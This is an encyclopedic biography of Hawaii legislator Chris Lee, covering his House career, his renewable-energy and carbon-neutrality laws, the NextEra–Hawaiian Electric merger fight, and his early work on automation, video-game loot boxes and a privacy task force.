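# Chris Lee of Hawaii: A Legislator's Career from Clean Energy to AI Policy

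## Election from Kailua and twelve years in the House, 2008 to 2020

Chris Lee, a Democrat from Kailua on Oahu, served in the Hawaii House of Representatives from 2008 to 2020 and has served in the state Senate since November 2020. He is best known for laws that commit Hawaii to renewable electricity and carbon neutrality by 2045. He later took up automation, video games, privacy, artificial intelligence and deepfakes (realistic audio, images or video, made or altered by software, that show people saying or doing things they did not). His career shows how a state legislator comes to work on AI in a small legislature, where one well-placed member can do much to advance or stall a subject.

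### How a bill becomes law in Hawaii

The House has 51 members, who serve two-year terms, and the Senate has 25, who normally serve four. Democrats dominate both. In 2009, Lee's first session, they held 45 House seats and 23 Senate seats, according to *The State of Hawaii Data Book 2008*, a statistical yearbook from the state's economic development department. In August 2026 they held 41 and 21, according to News From The States. With so few Republicans, Democrats mostly fight among themselves over who runs the House, and Lee's rise followed two of those fights.

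The Legislature meets for 60 working days a year, starting in January. *The Advocate's Guide to the Hawaii State Legislature* (Beck, Chu and colleagues, 2026) explains that only a legislator can file a bill, although the idea may come from a state agency, an interest group or a constituent. The legislators named on a bill when it is filed are its introducers. The guide treats the first one listed as the bill's author and the others as supporters, some stronger than others. Who introduced a bill is therefore a matter of record, but politicians' biographies often use "authored" more loosely, and a bill's text can change a great deal after filing.

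After a first vote, which is a formality, the chamber's leaders refer the bill to one or more committees according to its subject. Each committee hears public testimony, then passes the bill, amends it or takes no action on it. A bill that clears every committee and three floor votes goes to the other chamber and repeats the process. If the second chamber changes the text, members of both usually meet in a conference committee to agree on one version. The governor can then sign the bill, let it become law without a signature, or veto it. Two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto. An enacted bill becomes a numbered Act, and the numbering restarts each year, so Hawaii's laws have names such as "Act 97 of 2015".

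Legislators who cannot pass a bill, or do not yet want one, can offer a concurrent resolution. It needs a single floor vote in each chamber and does not go to the governor. It has no force of law and provides no funding, but legislators can use it to state the Legislature's position, request a study or set up a task force. Beck and colleagues note that such a study can help prepare for a later bill.

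About 90% of bills do not become law, according to the Hawaii Legislative Reference Bureau's *What Does It Take for a Bill to Become a Law in Hawaii?* (2026). Most of them miss a deadline, and committee chairs have decisive influence over which ones do. According to the bureau's *Committees & the Public Hearing Process*, the chair chooses which bills to hear, and a bill without a hearing dies. The chair also decides whether to hold a vote and whether to put the original or an amended version to that vote. Even after the bill moves on, a later committee needs the first chair's consent to make substantive changes within that chair's subject. If a chair does not act on a bill, a third of the chamber (17 members in the House) can vote to recall it after twenty days.

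### The 2008 campaign

Lee grew up in Kailua and attended 'Iolani School in Honolulu. Accounts of Lee's college education differ. A 2013 Hawaii State Legislature biography lists a bachelor's degree in political science from Oregon State University, a later one uses only the word "attended" for the university, and the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa's *Chris Lee* lists the subject as architecture.

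The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *2018 General Election Candidates* (2018) lists Hawaiian Airlines and the youth charity Big Brothers Big Sisters among Lee's earlier employers. Aguiar reported in *Schools, environment top concerns in diverse District 51*, published during the 2008 campaign, that Lee had also worked at the Capitol, as a researcher for the House Judiciary Committee and as office manager to Representative Della Au Belatti and then to Representative Scott Saiki. Belatti and Saiki both became leaders of the House while Lee was a member.

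Tommy Waters, the representative for District 51, chose not to run for reelection in 2008. The district had about 22,000 residents and included beachfront mansions in Lanikai and subsidized apartments in Waimanalo. Pang (2008) reported in *Kidani knocks Menor from Senate seat* that Lee, then 27, beat two other Democrats in the September primary. His opponents were Ikaika Anderson, an aide to the chairwoman of the Honolulu City Council, and Shawn Christensen, whose background was in film and television.

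Lee's Republican opponent in the general election, Quentin Kawananakoa, was much better known. Kawananakoa, a lawyer, had served in the House from 1994 to 1998 and had been its minority leader. He had also run for Congress two years earlier and lost, according to Arakawa (2008), in *Kawananakoa will run for state House*. He argued that Lee lacked experience. Lee, who named Barack Obama as an inspiration, promised to be "unafraid to stand up to old-boy politics", in an interview with Aguiar (2008), in *Upstart, veteran voice priorities*. Although he campaigned as an outsider, Lee had already worked in the Legislature for three years and cited that experience as a qualification.

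Schools were Lee's main issue. In answers printed in the Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *District 51* (2008), Lee said that enrollment had dropped by 11,000 students in a decade and that the state was looking for schools to close. Lee wanted to keep them open and use the lower enrollment to reduce class sizes. Lee's other proposals included training for small farmers at community colleges, a public vote on Honolulu's planned rail line, and a tax credit for working families. Energy was not among them. Kawananakoa, the other candidate, did raise it, calling for a move from imported oil to wind, waves and geothermal heat and pointing to his family's experiments with windmills and solar farms. Lee, who later became known for energy policy, seems to have taken it up after the election.

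The Honolulu Advertiser's *Windward-area endorsements* backed Lee, citing a detailed knowledge of the district. On November 4 Lee beat the Republican, Kawananakoa, by 5,885 votes to 3,374. Ballotpedia's *Chris Lee (Hawaii)* puts Lee's fundraising at $61,478 and Kawananakoa's at $155,929. Some of the Republican money was probably the candidate's own, since Ballotpedia's *Hawaii House of Representatives elections, 2008* ranks Kawananakoa among the largest donors to that year's House races, at $45,000. The year favored Democrats. Obama, who had grown up largely in Honolulu, took about 72% of Hawaii's presidential vote on the same day.

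None of Lee's later House races was closer than his first. He ran unopposed in every Democratic primary from 2010 to 2018 and in the 2016 general election.

| Year | Republican opponent | Lee's votes | Opponent's votes | Lee's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Quentin Kawananakoa | 5,885 | 3,374 | 63.6% |
| 2010 | Maka Wolfgramm | 5,626 | 2,050 | 73.3% |
| 2012 | Henry Vincent | 8,550 | 1,992 | 81.1% |
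| 2014 | Wayne Hikida | 5,881 | 3,070 | 65.7% |
| 2016 | none | – | – | – |
| 2018 | Noe Galea'i | 6,106 | 2,706 | 69.3% |

### A new speaker and the energy committee

Lee's first committees included Finance, Housing, and Energy and Environmental Protection. In the next Legislature, which opened in 2011, Speaker Calvin Say made him vice chair of Hawaiian Affairs, according to The Hawaii Independent's *Speaker Calvin Say announces House leadership, committee chairs*. Lee did not serve on the energy committee during that two-year Legislature.

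After the 2012 election, Joe Souki, a Democrat from Maui, formed a coalition of dissident Democrats and Republicans and ousted Say, the longest-serving speaker in the state's history. *Speaker-Elect Souki Names New House Leadership* (2013), from the Honolulu news site Civil Beat, lists Saiki as majority leader and Lee as chair of Energy and Environmental Protection. The vice chair was Cynthia Thielen, a Republican from the neighboring district. Lee may have owed the post to a former employer; this is an inference, but the timing fits. Civil Beat later described the faction around Saiki and Representative Sylvia Luke as having helped make Souki speaker.

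Lee's later House biography dates his chairmanship of the energy committee from 2012 to 2018, which puts the start slightly early. The Hawaii House of Representatives' *Notice of Hearing* (2012), for a committee meeting that April, lists Denny Coffman as chair and does not list Lee as a member. January 2013 is a safer start date, and the biography's date may be based on the election two months earlier. Lee chaired the committee through the 2018 session, and the Legislature passed the 2045 energy laws during those years.

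### Marriage equality and money in politics

In the first year as a chair, Lee also worked outside energy policy as a spokesperson for the campaign to legalize same-sex marriage in Hawaii. The Legislature passed the bill in a special session, and Governor Neil Abercrombie signed it in November 2013, making Hawaii the 15th state to allow same-sex marriage. Lee's official biography describes helping to "lead the campaign", but this is a politician's own account and doesn't show how much Lee affected the result. The episode does show Lee working through public argument rather than a chair's usual power over the hearing schedule, because Karl Rhoads chaired the Judiciary Committee and Lee was an ordinary member.

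Campaign finance had been a theme of Lee's for longer. His 2012 campaign website, as recorded by Ballotpedia, had a section headed "Taking Money Out Of Politics," with a complaint that the interests writing the largest checks get the most access. In 2013 the Legislature passed Act 112, which requires super PACs to name their top donors in their election advertising. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend without limit as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate. Accounts of Lee's career describe him as the Act's author. The law is modest, since it does not limit spending, but it followed directly on a campaign promise.

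### Majority whip and Judiciary chair

Biographies also call Lee a former majority whip. One of them, *The Honorable Chris Lee*, from NCEL, an association of environmental legislators, gives no dates, but news reports and House resolutions do. Lee was not one of the three whips in January 2013. By late 2016, Lee was assistant majority leader and was staying in that post, according to Civil Beat's *House Adds to Leadership Team* (2016).

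On May 4, 2017, the House changed speakers again, voting 39 to 9 to replace Souki with Saiki. Later that month, Civil Beat's *Saiki New House Leadership Is the Face of Hawaii* (2017) listed Belatti as vice speaker and Lee as one of five majority whips, up from a single whip before. Lee had once managed the offices of both Saiki and Belatti. Saiki wanted the whips to count votes, watch the committees and keep members in touch with the leadership. Civil Beat observed that the new posts had gone to people loyal to the Saiki and Luke faction.

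The Hawaii House of Representatives formally recorded the change on August 28 in *Acknowledging and Recognizing Amendments to the Caucus Leadership* (2017), a resolution that named Lee a whip and ended the earlier post. His time as whip therefore began in May 2017 if dated from the announcement, or in August if dated from the resolution. He was still a whip in the Legislature of 2019 and 2020, his last in the House. By then the 51-member chamber had nine whips, so the title is better evidence of his standing with the leadership than of power over any particular bill.

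In January 2019, the Hawaii House of Representatives' *Acknowledging and Recognizing the Caucus Leaders and Naming the Chairs* (2019) made Lee chair of Judiciary and named Nicole Lowen to succeed Lee as chair of the energy committee. Judiciary is one of the few committees with its own full-time staff, and Lee had started out there as a researcher. It covers criminal law, the courts and elections, which is a wider field than energy. Questions about privacy and faked images would soon arise there. Lee chaired the committee until moving to the Senate in November 2020.

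## Clean energy and climate laws

Lee's best-known laws date from his years as chair of the House energy committee. The renewable electricity law imposes duties on utilities and allows penalties, while the carbon neutrality law is much weaker and mostly sets out what state agencies should consider. A long fight over who would own the state's largest electric company took place between the passage of the two laws.

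### The 100% renewable electricity law

Act 97 of 2015 extended Hawaii's renewable portfolio standard, the share of renewable electricity that each utility must reach by set dates. The old standard ended at 40% in 2030. The Hawaii State Legislature's *A Bill for an Act Relating to Renewable Standards* (2015) kept that requirement, raised the one for 2020 from 25% to 30%, and added 70% by the end of 2040 and 100% by the end of 2045. Hawaii was the first state to set a 100% standard, according to the Office of the Governor of Hawaii's *Governor Ige signs bill setting 100 percent renewable energy goal* (2015).

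The Act's opening findings focus on the billions of dollars that imported fuel drains from the state's economy each year, rather than on climate. The standard covers only electricity, so it excludes the fuel burned by cars, ships and planes. The definitions section of the Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Renewable Portfolio Standards* lists wind, sun, water and geothermal heat as renewable sources, along with biofuels, crops and municipal trash. A grid could therefore burn biofuels, crops or trash and still legally count as fully renewable. Utilities may also combine their portfolios to reach the target (Clean Air Task Force, 2025), so one island can make up for another.

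Until 2022, the state calculated its renewable share by dividing renewable electricity by the utility's sales. Rooftop solar power counted as renewable electricity, but sales did not include the power that households made and used themselves or the power lost in the wires. Both omissions made the renewable share look higher than it was.

Suppose an island generates 1,000 gigawatt-hours in a year, 790 from renewable sources and 210 from oil. Rooftop panels supply 160 of the renewable gigawatt-hours, and the households that own the panels use all of that power themselves. The island's other 840 gigawatt-hours go through the grid, which loses 50 on the way, so the utility sells 790.

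| Formula | Calculation | Reported share |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sales (until 2022) | 790 ÷ 790 | 100% |
| Share of generation (since 2022) | 790 ÷ 1,000 | 79% |

The numbers in this example are invented, but a real plan showed the same kind of gap. In 2016, a plan from Hawaiian Electric, the utility that serves most of the state, implied that it could reach "100%" with only 79% of generation renewable. The Hawaii State Legislature cited that plan in *A Bill for an Act Relating to Renewable Portfolio Standards* (2022), which became Act 240 and switched the targets for 2030 and later to generation. The utility on the example island would now also have to replace the remaining 210 gigawatt-hours of oil power.

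A utility that misses a target has 90 days to explain why to the Public Utilities Commission, the state regulator. Under the Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Waivers, extensions, and incentives*, the commission can then waive the target or give the utility more time. It can also impose penalties of whatever size it chooses after a hearing. The Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Renewable portfolio standards* lets it forgive those penalties if the cause was beyond the utility's reasonable control. The long list of acceptable causes includes storms, strikes, permit problems and a shortage of cost-effective renewable power.

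Act 97 itself added an excuse for utilities that miss the standards. After 2030, a utility may argue that it could not get enough renewable power in a way that benefits Hawaii's economy compared with fossil fuels. Act 240 added another excuse, for fossil power from plants the utility does not own or control. The commission also reviews the standards every five years and may revise them. The 2045 target is binding, but the commission could lawfully relax it in several ways if it judged the target too expensive.

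### The fight over Hawaiian Electric

In 2014 NextEra Energy, a Florida power company, agreed to buy Hawaiian Electric's parent for $4.3 billion. The parent's utilities supplied electricity to every county except Kauai, which has a customer-owned cooperative, according to Civil Beat's *State, County Lawmakers Want to Explore Public Utility Option for Hawaii* (2015). The sale needed the commission's approval.

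Lee's first formal step was to sponsor a mild House resolution, recorded in LegiScan's *HI HR158* (2015), that asked the commission to protect the public interest in its review. The House adopted it on April 9, 2015. Representative Nicole Lowen offered a separate resolution supporting local ownership and control of utilities, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Legislators take aim at HEI-NextEra merger*. In July, Governor David Ige's administration opposed the deal as it stood. The main reason, according to the Office of the Governor of Hawaii's *State releases testimony opposing proposed HEI, NextEra merger* (2015), was that the deal fit poorly with the 100% target, which Ige had signed into law six weeks before.

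On September 3, 2015, Lee and other state and county politicians called for a study of publicly owned utilities. Lee argued that a public utility tends to charge less because it does not have to earn profits for shareholders. The Hawaii House Blog's *Lawmakers Call for Exploration of Publicly Owned Utilities for Hawaii* (2015) put the number of leaders involved at more than forty, while the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Lawmakers say Hawaii should explore alternatives to NextEra* reported more than 20 present. The larger number may include supporters who did not attend. Later that month, Civil Beat's *Pod Squad Rep. Chris Lee Explains Why He's Against the NextEra Deal* (2015) described Lee as opposed to the sale "so far at least".

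Lee then tried to change the test for approval. In early 2016 his committee passed House Bill 2567, which would have required a utility merger to bring a "substantial net benefit". Kevin Katsura, a lawyer for Hawaiian Electric, objected that the commission already had a public-interest standard and needed discretion to judge each merger (Civil Beat, *Hawaiian Electric Against Substantial Net Benefit for Utility Merger*, 2016). By then, more than half of residents wanted the commission to reject the sale, according to a poll cited by the trade publication Utility Dive.

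That June, Lee wrote in a commentary that NextEra already had contractual control over Hawaiian Electric's decisions. In Civil Beat's *Hawaiian Electric Calls Its Own Shots on Energy Projects* (2016), the utility's head of renewable energy purchasing called this untrue and said Lee's commentary was "full of misinformation".

The commission turned down the sale on July 15, 2016, by two votes to none, with one member abstaining. It applied the ordinary public-interest test, not the stricter one in Lee's bill. The Hawaii Public Utilities Commission's *PUC Votes to Not Approve the HECO Companies and NextEra Energy's Joint* (2016) accepted that NextEra was fit to run the utilities but found five faults in the offer:

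- The benefits to customers were too small and too uncertain. They included $60 million in credits on bills, which depended on conditions that the companies had defined only vaguely.
- Customers had too little protection if NextEra or one of its hundreds of affiliates went bankrupt.
- On clean energy, NextEra promised "best efforts" and made few specific commitments, especially on rooftop solar.
- The companies did not show how much say Hawaii would keep in running the utilities.
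- They did not show that other energy suppliers could still compete fairly.

Lee called the decision "a huge win for local consumers". NextEra dropped the bid and paid $95 million in break-up fees and other costs, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *NextEra ends merger deal, will pay Hawaiian Electric $95 million*.

The Hawaii State Legislature's official House biography of Lee goes further, crediting him with having "successfully led the opposition" and saying the takeover would have added billions to electric bills. Lee was among the deal's most prominent opponents in the Legislature. But the governor's administration also fought it, and the state's Consumer Advocate, which represents utility customers, backed the rejection in the Hawaii Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs' *State Consumer Advocate Supports the Commission's Denial of the NextEra-HECO Merger* (2016). In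 its announced reasons, the commission found the promised savings unreliable but did not find that the takeover would add billions in costs.

Some people still think the state made a mistake. *NextEra merger would have improved HECO* (2023), a letter from Florida that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser printed a few weeks after the Maui wildfires, pointed out that NextEra had buried power lines or replaced wooden poles in its home state. The commission did not dispute NextEra's record or resources, but it doubted that the company had bound itself to do anything specific in Hawaii.

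### Paying utilities for performance

The rejection left Hawaiian Electric independent but did not change how it made money. Under traditional regulation, a utility's allowed revenue depends on the value of the plants and wires it has paid for, so the utility has a reason to build its own equipment even when a customer's solar panels or another company's plant would cost less.

Act 5 of 2018, the Hawaii Ratepayer Protection Act, was meant to break that link. The Hawaii State Legislature's *A Bill for an Act Relating to Energy* (2018) gave the commission until January 1, 2020, to create rewards and penalties that tie a utility's revenue to its performance. The commission had to consider factors including affordability, reliability, customer satisfaction, access to data and the speed of connecting renewable power. Cooperatives are exempt because their customers own them.

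Lee told Utility Dive that the state could not wait, because in many places leaving the grid had become cheaper than staying on it. If enough customers left, the old business model would fail. Objections at the bill's first hearing mainly concerned timing and detail. In *Relating to Energy*, Nishina (2018) argued for the Consumer Advocate that the commission was already working on such incentives and that hasty ones could raise bills or give the utility undeserved windfalls. Hawaiian Electric warned that the draft could penalize it for events outside its control. By the signing in April 2018, the company supported the law and the commission had opened a formal proceeding to work out the details.

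That proceeding produced a framework in December 2020 under which an index linked to inflation, rather than the utility's spending, would set most of the utility's revenue for five years. Near the end of that period, the commission allowed a traditional review based on projected costs. In June 2026, eight years after Act 5, legislators objected in Act 93, whose text appears in Civil Beat's *SB 2487* (2026). They warned of a return to "cost-plus" pricing and large rate increases, and told the commission to set performance-based incentives by January 1, 2027.

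### Carbon neutrality, sea level and schools

Act 15 of 2018 covers the whole economy, including transportation, but requires much less. The Hawaii State Legislature's *A Bill for an Act Relating to Environmental Protection* (2018) sets a target for the state to absorb more greenhouse gas than it emits "as quickly as practicable, but no later than 2045". Strictly speaking, this goes beyond carbon neutrality, in which the two amounts are equal.

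The Act imposes procedural duties. A state climate commission "shall endeavor" to reach the target. Since 2020, agencies have had to consider how their plans and decisions affect it, but they weigh that against their main purpose, so a highway department could consider the target and still build a highway. The Act sets no emissions limit for companies and no penalty for missing the target date. Its most concrete result was a permanent task force, with $150,000 for its first year, to study how farms, forests and city trees could absorb more carbon. Governor Ige used the word "pledge", an accurate description of the target, in the Office of the Governor of Hawaii's *Governor David Ige signs bills to set carbon-neutral goal* (2018).

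Ige signed Act 17 on the same day, June 4, 2018. The Act's text, the Hawaii State Legislature's *A Bill for an Act Relating to Environmental Protection* (2018), requires the state's environmental council to adopt rules requiring every environmental assessment and environmental impact statement to consider sea level rise, using the best available data. These reports describe a project's likely effects before officials decide on it. The Act does not forbid building near the shore, but it makes it harder for developers and agencies to ignore sea level rise.

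Two other laws, from 2015 and 2016, direct university campuses and public schools to become net-zero by 2035, generating as much energy as they use. Caron described the university measure in *Hawaii to adopt 100 percent renewable portfolio standard* as part of the same push as Act 97. According to NCEL, the US Green Building Council's Center for Green Schools and a partner organization chose Lee as best policymaker in 2016 for writing the campus legislation.

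Lee's role in transportation law is less clear. NCEL credits Lee with legislation directing the state to eliminate fossil fuels from ground transportation, and a biography from Veloz, an electric-vehicle group, extends this to "land, sea, and air". Neither biography names a bill or an Act, so they are weak evidence for the claim, though it may be right. The findings in Act 15 mention a promise to end fossil fuels in ground transportation by 2045, but the county mayors made that promise.

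### Cost and feasibility

The main worry about cost, which legislators shared, is that a utility legally required to buy renewable power has a weak bargaining position. Act 97 says the move past 2030 must keep electricity affordable and must not lead developers to raise prices artificially, and it requires the commission to study whether developers do so.

Lee has answered that renewable power is cheaper. In 2015, Lee told Yoshioka, in *Hawaii First in the Nation to Set 100% Renewable Energy Goal*, that the target was a necessary step toward lower electricity costs. Three years later, Lee put the savings so far at more than a third of a billion dollars (Yoshioka, *Electricity Ratepayer Protection Act Signed into Law*). This figure appears to count oil that the utilities did not have to buy. It is a poor guide to electricity bills because, according to the findings of Act 5, utilities spend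 their fuel savings on new equipment. The Legislature had better support for the cost argument by 2022, when it cited studies showing that a faster switch would cost less than the existing schedule.

Some doubt that a distant target with so many ways out will ever bind anyone. Defenders see the flexibility as realistic. Jeff Mikulina, director of the clean-energy group Blue Planet Foundation, told Yoshioka that any detailed plan made in 2018 would be wrong within five years. The next real test comes at the end of 2030, when renewable sources must supply 40% of generation. Renewable shares reported under the old formula do not show how close the utilities are to that target, because the new formula gives a lower share for the same mix of power plants.

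### Who deserves the credit

Biographies say that Lee "authored" these laws. The claim is well supported for Act 97. LegiScan's *HI HB623* (2015) lists Lee as the only sponsor, and his committee was the first to amend and pass the bill. Other legislators also shaped its contents. The bill entered final negotiations with a date of 2050, which the conference committee changed to 2045, according to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Conference Committee Rep. No. 11* (2015). Senators Mike Gabbard and Rosalyn Baker and Representatives Lee and Scott Nishimoto led the committee. One member of each chamber voted against the result.

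Lee may not have written all of the bill's text either. A draft of a Senate bill from the same session (Hawaii State Legislature, 2015) has nearly the same findings and purpose clause but sets a 2040 target. Probably one text was based partly on the other, or both came from a common draft. Blue Planet had also been campaigning against fossil fuels for eight years by then.

Lee was also the only sponsor listed for Act 15 in LegiScan's *HI HB2182* (2018). The bill he filed, the Hawaii State Legislature's *A Bill for an Act Relating to Environmental Protection* (2018), was mostly about carbon farming and mentioned 2045 only as a goal in its statement of purpose. Lee's committee made that goal a statutory target, as its report shows (Hawaii State Legislature, 2018). The target appears again among the changes listed in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Conference Committee Rep. No. 45-18* (2018),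 which suggests that the Senate had removed or weakened it and that the negotiators restored it. The negotiators were Lee and Lowen for the House and Gabbard, Lorraine Inouye and J. Kalani English for the Senate. A biography from the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa treats Acts 97 and 15 as a single 2015 law, although they passed three years apart.

The Hawaii State Legislature's *Conference Committee Rep. No. 23-18* (2018) shows Lee leading the House negotiators on Act 17, alongside Lowen and Kaniela Ing. Gabbard, English and Karl Rhoads led for the Senate. Lee therefore helped get the law passed, though this role does not establish that he wrote it.

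The word "authored" is least accurate for Act 5. The official sheet for the bill lists one introducer, Senator Stanley Chang. Lee had sponsored a House bill with the same name a year earlier, according to Utility Dive, and LegiScan's *HI HB1283* (2017) lists seven Democratic sponsors in all. That bill stalled in a committee other than Lee's. When Chang's version reached the House in 2018, Lee's committee passed it without changes, according to LegiScan's *HI SB2939* (2018). By then legislators had been hearing versions of the idea for more than five years, according to The Hawaii Independent's *Hawaii ties its electric utilities' revenue to performance of key functions*.

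## First technology measures in the House: automation, loot boxes and privacy, 2017 to 2020

On his campaign website in 2012, Lee presented digital technology as a source of jobs. An excerpt kept by Ballotpedia reads, "Everyone wants to live in Hawaii, but not everyone can work here." Lee proposed turning the West Oahu plain into a center for film production and computer-generated special effects, with hotels and restaurants to serve it.

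Five years later Lee was warning that technology would destroy jobs, and by 2020 he had also taken on video game companies and sellers of personal data. He gave a different reason for each measure, but all three appear to respond to companies adopting new technology faster than lawmakers were regulating it. The work was a sideline at first. Lee's official Hawaii State Legislature biography from his Judiciary years covers energy, marriage equality, guns and money in politics, but not technology.

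### Automation and basic income

In March 2017 Lee introduced House Concurrent Resolution 89, which concerned automation and universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. The resolution, *Requesting the Department of Labor and Industrial Relations* (Hawaii State Legislature, 2017), warns that automation and other innovation may soon replace hundreds of thousands of jobs in Hawaii, in fields from taxi driving to law. Without giving sources, it predicts that self-driving cars will crash once every six million miles, compared with once every 60,000 for human drivers, and credits IBM's Watson computer with helping to diagnose cancer four times more accurately than nurses.

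The resolution declared that "all families in Hawaii deserve basic financial security". It also asked the state's labor and economic development departments to convene a "basic economic security working group" of legislators, officials, economists, employers and unions. The group's tasks were to:

- assess how exposed Hawaii's jobs were to automation and globalization;
- work out what the state spent on its social safety net, and what it would spend as jobs disappeared;
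- analyze ways to provide economic security, including a full or partial basic income;
- follow trials elsewhere and look for partners to fund or publish research.

The second task matched Lee's own argument. In a podcast interview reported by BIEN (2017), a network that promotes basic income, Lee said that if the state did nothing, the cost of existing programs would "go through the roof". On this view, a basic income should be compared with the future cost of unemployment, which would be higher than today's welfare budget. The argument depends on the forecast of job losses, which the working group was supposed to check.

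Unions and the Chamber of Commerce testified in favor, according to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Stand. Com. Rep. No. 1746* (2017). Both sides can support a study more easily than a payment that someone has to fund. The Legislature adopted the resolution on May 5, 2017, the day after Saiki became speaker. The sponsors of an identical House resolution included Saiki, Luke and one Republican, according to LegiScan's *HI HR51* (2017).

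The resolution, which was not a law, only asked for research in which basic income was one option. Some national coverage that June got this wrong. NationofChange's *Hawaii could be the first state to implement universal basic income* (2017) called it a bill and a "progressive new law". Spotlight on Poverty's *Hawaii Examines Universal Basic Income in Effort to Increase Economic Security* reported that legislators had passed "legislation" and that Hawaii was taking concrete steps toward implementing a basic income. Civil Beat's *Is Hawaii Ready for a Guaranteed Basic Income* (2017) correctly described it as a plan for a study, and quoted Lee calling the attention "a bit unexpected".

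In a Reddit post quoted by Common Dreams (2017), Lee described a modest aim: "to start a conversation about our future". The working group's first report was not due until about the end of 2017, so the headlines came before the group had any findings.

### Star Wars and loot boxes

A loot box is a paid item in a video game whose contents depend on chance. In November 2017, players were angry that loot boxes in Electronic Arts' *Star Wars Battlefront II* could give paying players an advantage. *‘Star Wars Battlefront II’ Developer Caves on In-Game Purchases Amid Gamer Outcry* (Huddleston, 2017) reported that the company switched off all in-game purchases the night before the game's release.

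Four days later, Lee and Representative Sean Quinlan, another Democrat, held a press conference. "This game is a Star Wars-themed online casino," Lee said (Khan, 2017, *The State Of Hawaii Investigating EA For "Predatory Practices"*). Despite the article's headline, Lee was describing possible legislation, not an official investigation of the company. Quinlan compared the game to Joe Camel, a cartoon character once used to sell cigarettes, and said that "we shouldn't allow Star Wars to encourage our kids to gamble" (Twinfinite). Lee wanted to act before loot boxes became "the norm for every new game" and was already talking to legislators in other states (GameSpot, *US State Representative Says Star Wars Battlefront 2's Loot Boxes Are "Predatory"*).

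Lee's interest in loot boxes was partly personal. "I grew up playing games my whole life," he said in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Bills target video games with rewards for a price* in February 2018. He said he had watched the game industry go from creating new things to exploiting people, especially children.

Legislators filed two pairs of matching bills in January 2018, one pair to set an age limit and the other to require publishers to disclose the odds. A fifth bill proposed a digital gaming commission.

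| Bill | Proposal as introduced | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| HB 2686 | Ban sales of games with loot boxes to people under 21 | Never left its first House committee |
| SB 3024 | Same as HB 2686 | Passed the Senate, died in the House |
| HB 2727 | Require warning labels and disclosure of the odds | Passed the House, died in the Senate |
| SB 3025 | Same as HB 2727 | Passed the Senate; a House committee replaced its text; died in April |
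| HB 2471 | Create a digital gaming commission | Died in April, after the Senate named negotiators |

The Hawaii Tribune-Herald credited Lee with spearheading the House bills, but LegiScan's *HI HB2686* (2018) lists Quinlan first among the eight sponsors. By the usual convention, this means Quinlan wrote the age limit and Lee supported it.

Three of the bills passed their first chamber unanimously on March 6. Those votes committed legislators to very little, because each bill had a placeholder effective date of 2050. Lee told the Hawaii Tribune-Herald (2018) that such dates are customary and keep discussion going, and that legislators would have set a much earlier date before final passage.

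### The industry's answer

The Entertainment Software Association, which represents game publishers, argued that loot boxes are not gambling under US law. Gambling requires a player to stake something of value on a chance to win something of value. The association said items in a game have no value outside it, so there is no prize. Some websites sell such items for real money, but the association replied that this breaks the games' terms of service.

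That reply shows that the sales break the rules, but it doesn't show that the items are worthless. TechNet, a technology lobbying group, compared loot boxes to packs of baseball cards, which society has long accepted. The comparison fits poorly with the publishers' argument, because people can legally resell valuable cards.

Whether loot boxes count as gambling also mattered less to the disclosure bills, since a state can require sellers to reveal the odds of a purchase without calling it a bet. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Calling Upon Digital Game Developers and Publishers to Cease Predatory Practices* (2018), a resolution offered that March, describes patents for systems that would raise or lower a player's odds according to how likely that player was to keep spending. If publishers used such systems, disclosure would face a harder problem, because a single published figure would be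 of little use to an individual player.

HB 2727 would have let the state's consumer affairs department audit games to check the published odds, according to GameSpot's *If This New Video Game Loot Box Bill Becomes Law*. A House committee added money for auditing the games' code but left the amount blank (Hawaii State Legislature, *HB2727 HD1 HSCR755*, 2018). Local retailers joined the publishers in opposing the bill.

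### How the bills failed

Lee told the Hawaii Tribune-Herald that HB 2686 had been dropped because the matching Senate bill was making good progress. But the Senate bill then went to the same House committee, Consumer Protection and Commerce, and stalled there. Brestovansky (2018), in *‘Loot box’ bills fail to advance*, reported that the committee also replaced everything about games in SB 3025 with a rule about fast-food and other franchises that do not take part in national promotions. The amended bill also failed.

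Lee chaired the energy committee at the time but did not sit on the Consumer Protection and Commerce Committee, so he did not control the hearings as he had for Act 97.

Electronic Arts changed the game anyway. *Electronic Arts Will Not Sell 'Loot Crates' in Star Wars* (Morris, 2018) reported the company's mid-March 2018 announcement that players would earn all upgrades by playing, and described a backlash that had badly hurt the game's finances. Lee had told the Hawaii Tribune-Herald that the industry would have to respond "if enough of the market reacts". But the backlash began before Lee and Quinlan spoke up, and there is little sign that the Hawaii bills caused the change.

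In April 2019 the House adopted a milder measure, a resolution to convene an advisory group on gambling and predatory practices in digital games, according to LegiScan's *HI HR199* (2019). A committee had shelved a similar resolution the year before.

### The privacy task force

Lee said he took up privacy after a journalist asked about location data and about people being followed into buildings. The conversation led to a bill, HB 702 of 2019. Lee said in August 2019 that the question was "what opened this up to me," according to the Twenty-first Century Privacy Law Task Force's *Meeting Minutes* (2019).

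The Legislature had created the task force that April through House Concurrent Resolution 225. *Convening a Task Force to Examine and Recommend Laws and Regulations* (Hawaii State Legislature, 2019), the text of the resolution, made the chair of the House Judiciary Committee, then Lee, one of the two co-chairs. Lee was also the only sponsor of an identical House resolution, according to LegiScan's *HI HR200* (2019), so he probably helped design the task force as well as lead it. Senator Michelle Kidani was the other co-chair. The members included state lawyers, a Honolulu prosecutor and the state's information security chief, and the co-chairs invited others, including the ACLU and the internet provider Charter Communications.

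The Twenty-first Century Privacy Law Task Force met five times and delivered its *Report to the Legislature* (2020) on February 5, 2020. The report listed sixteen privacy protections that other governments had adopted or considered. Hawaii had one of them, a 2006 law requiring organizations to tell people when their data leaks.

Even that law applied only when a leak combined a person's name with a Social Security number, an identity card number or the means to get into a financial account. A leak of email addresses with medical records would not have counted. The task force recommended a broader definition that would cover such a leak, as well as leaks involving fingerprints, health insurance numbers or the last four digits of a Social Security number. It warned that someone who knows those four digits and a person's approximate age and birthplace can guess the whole number about one time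 in fifty.

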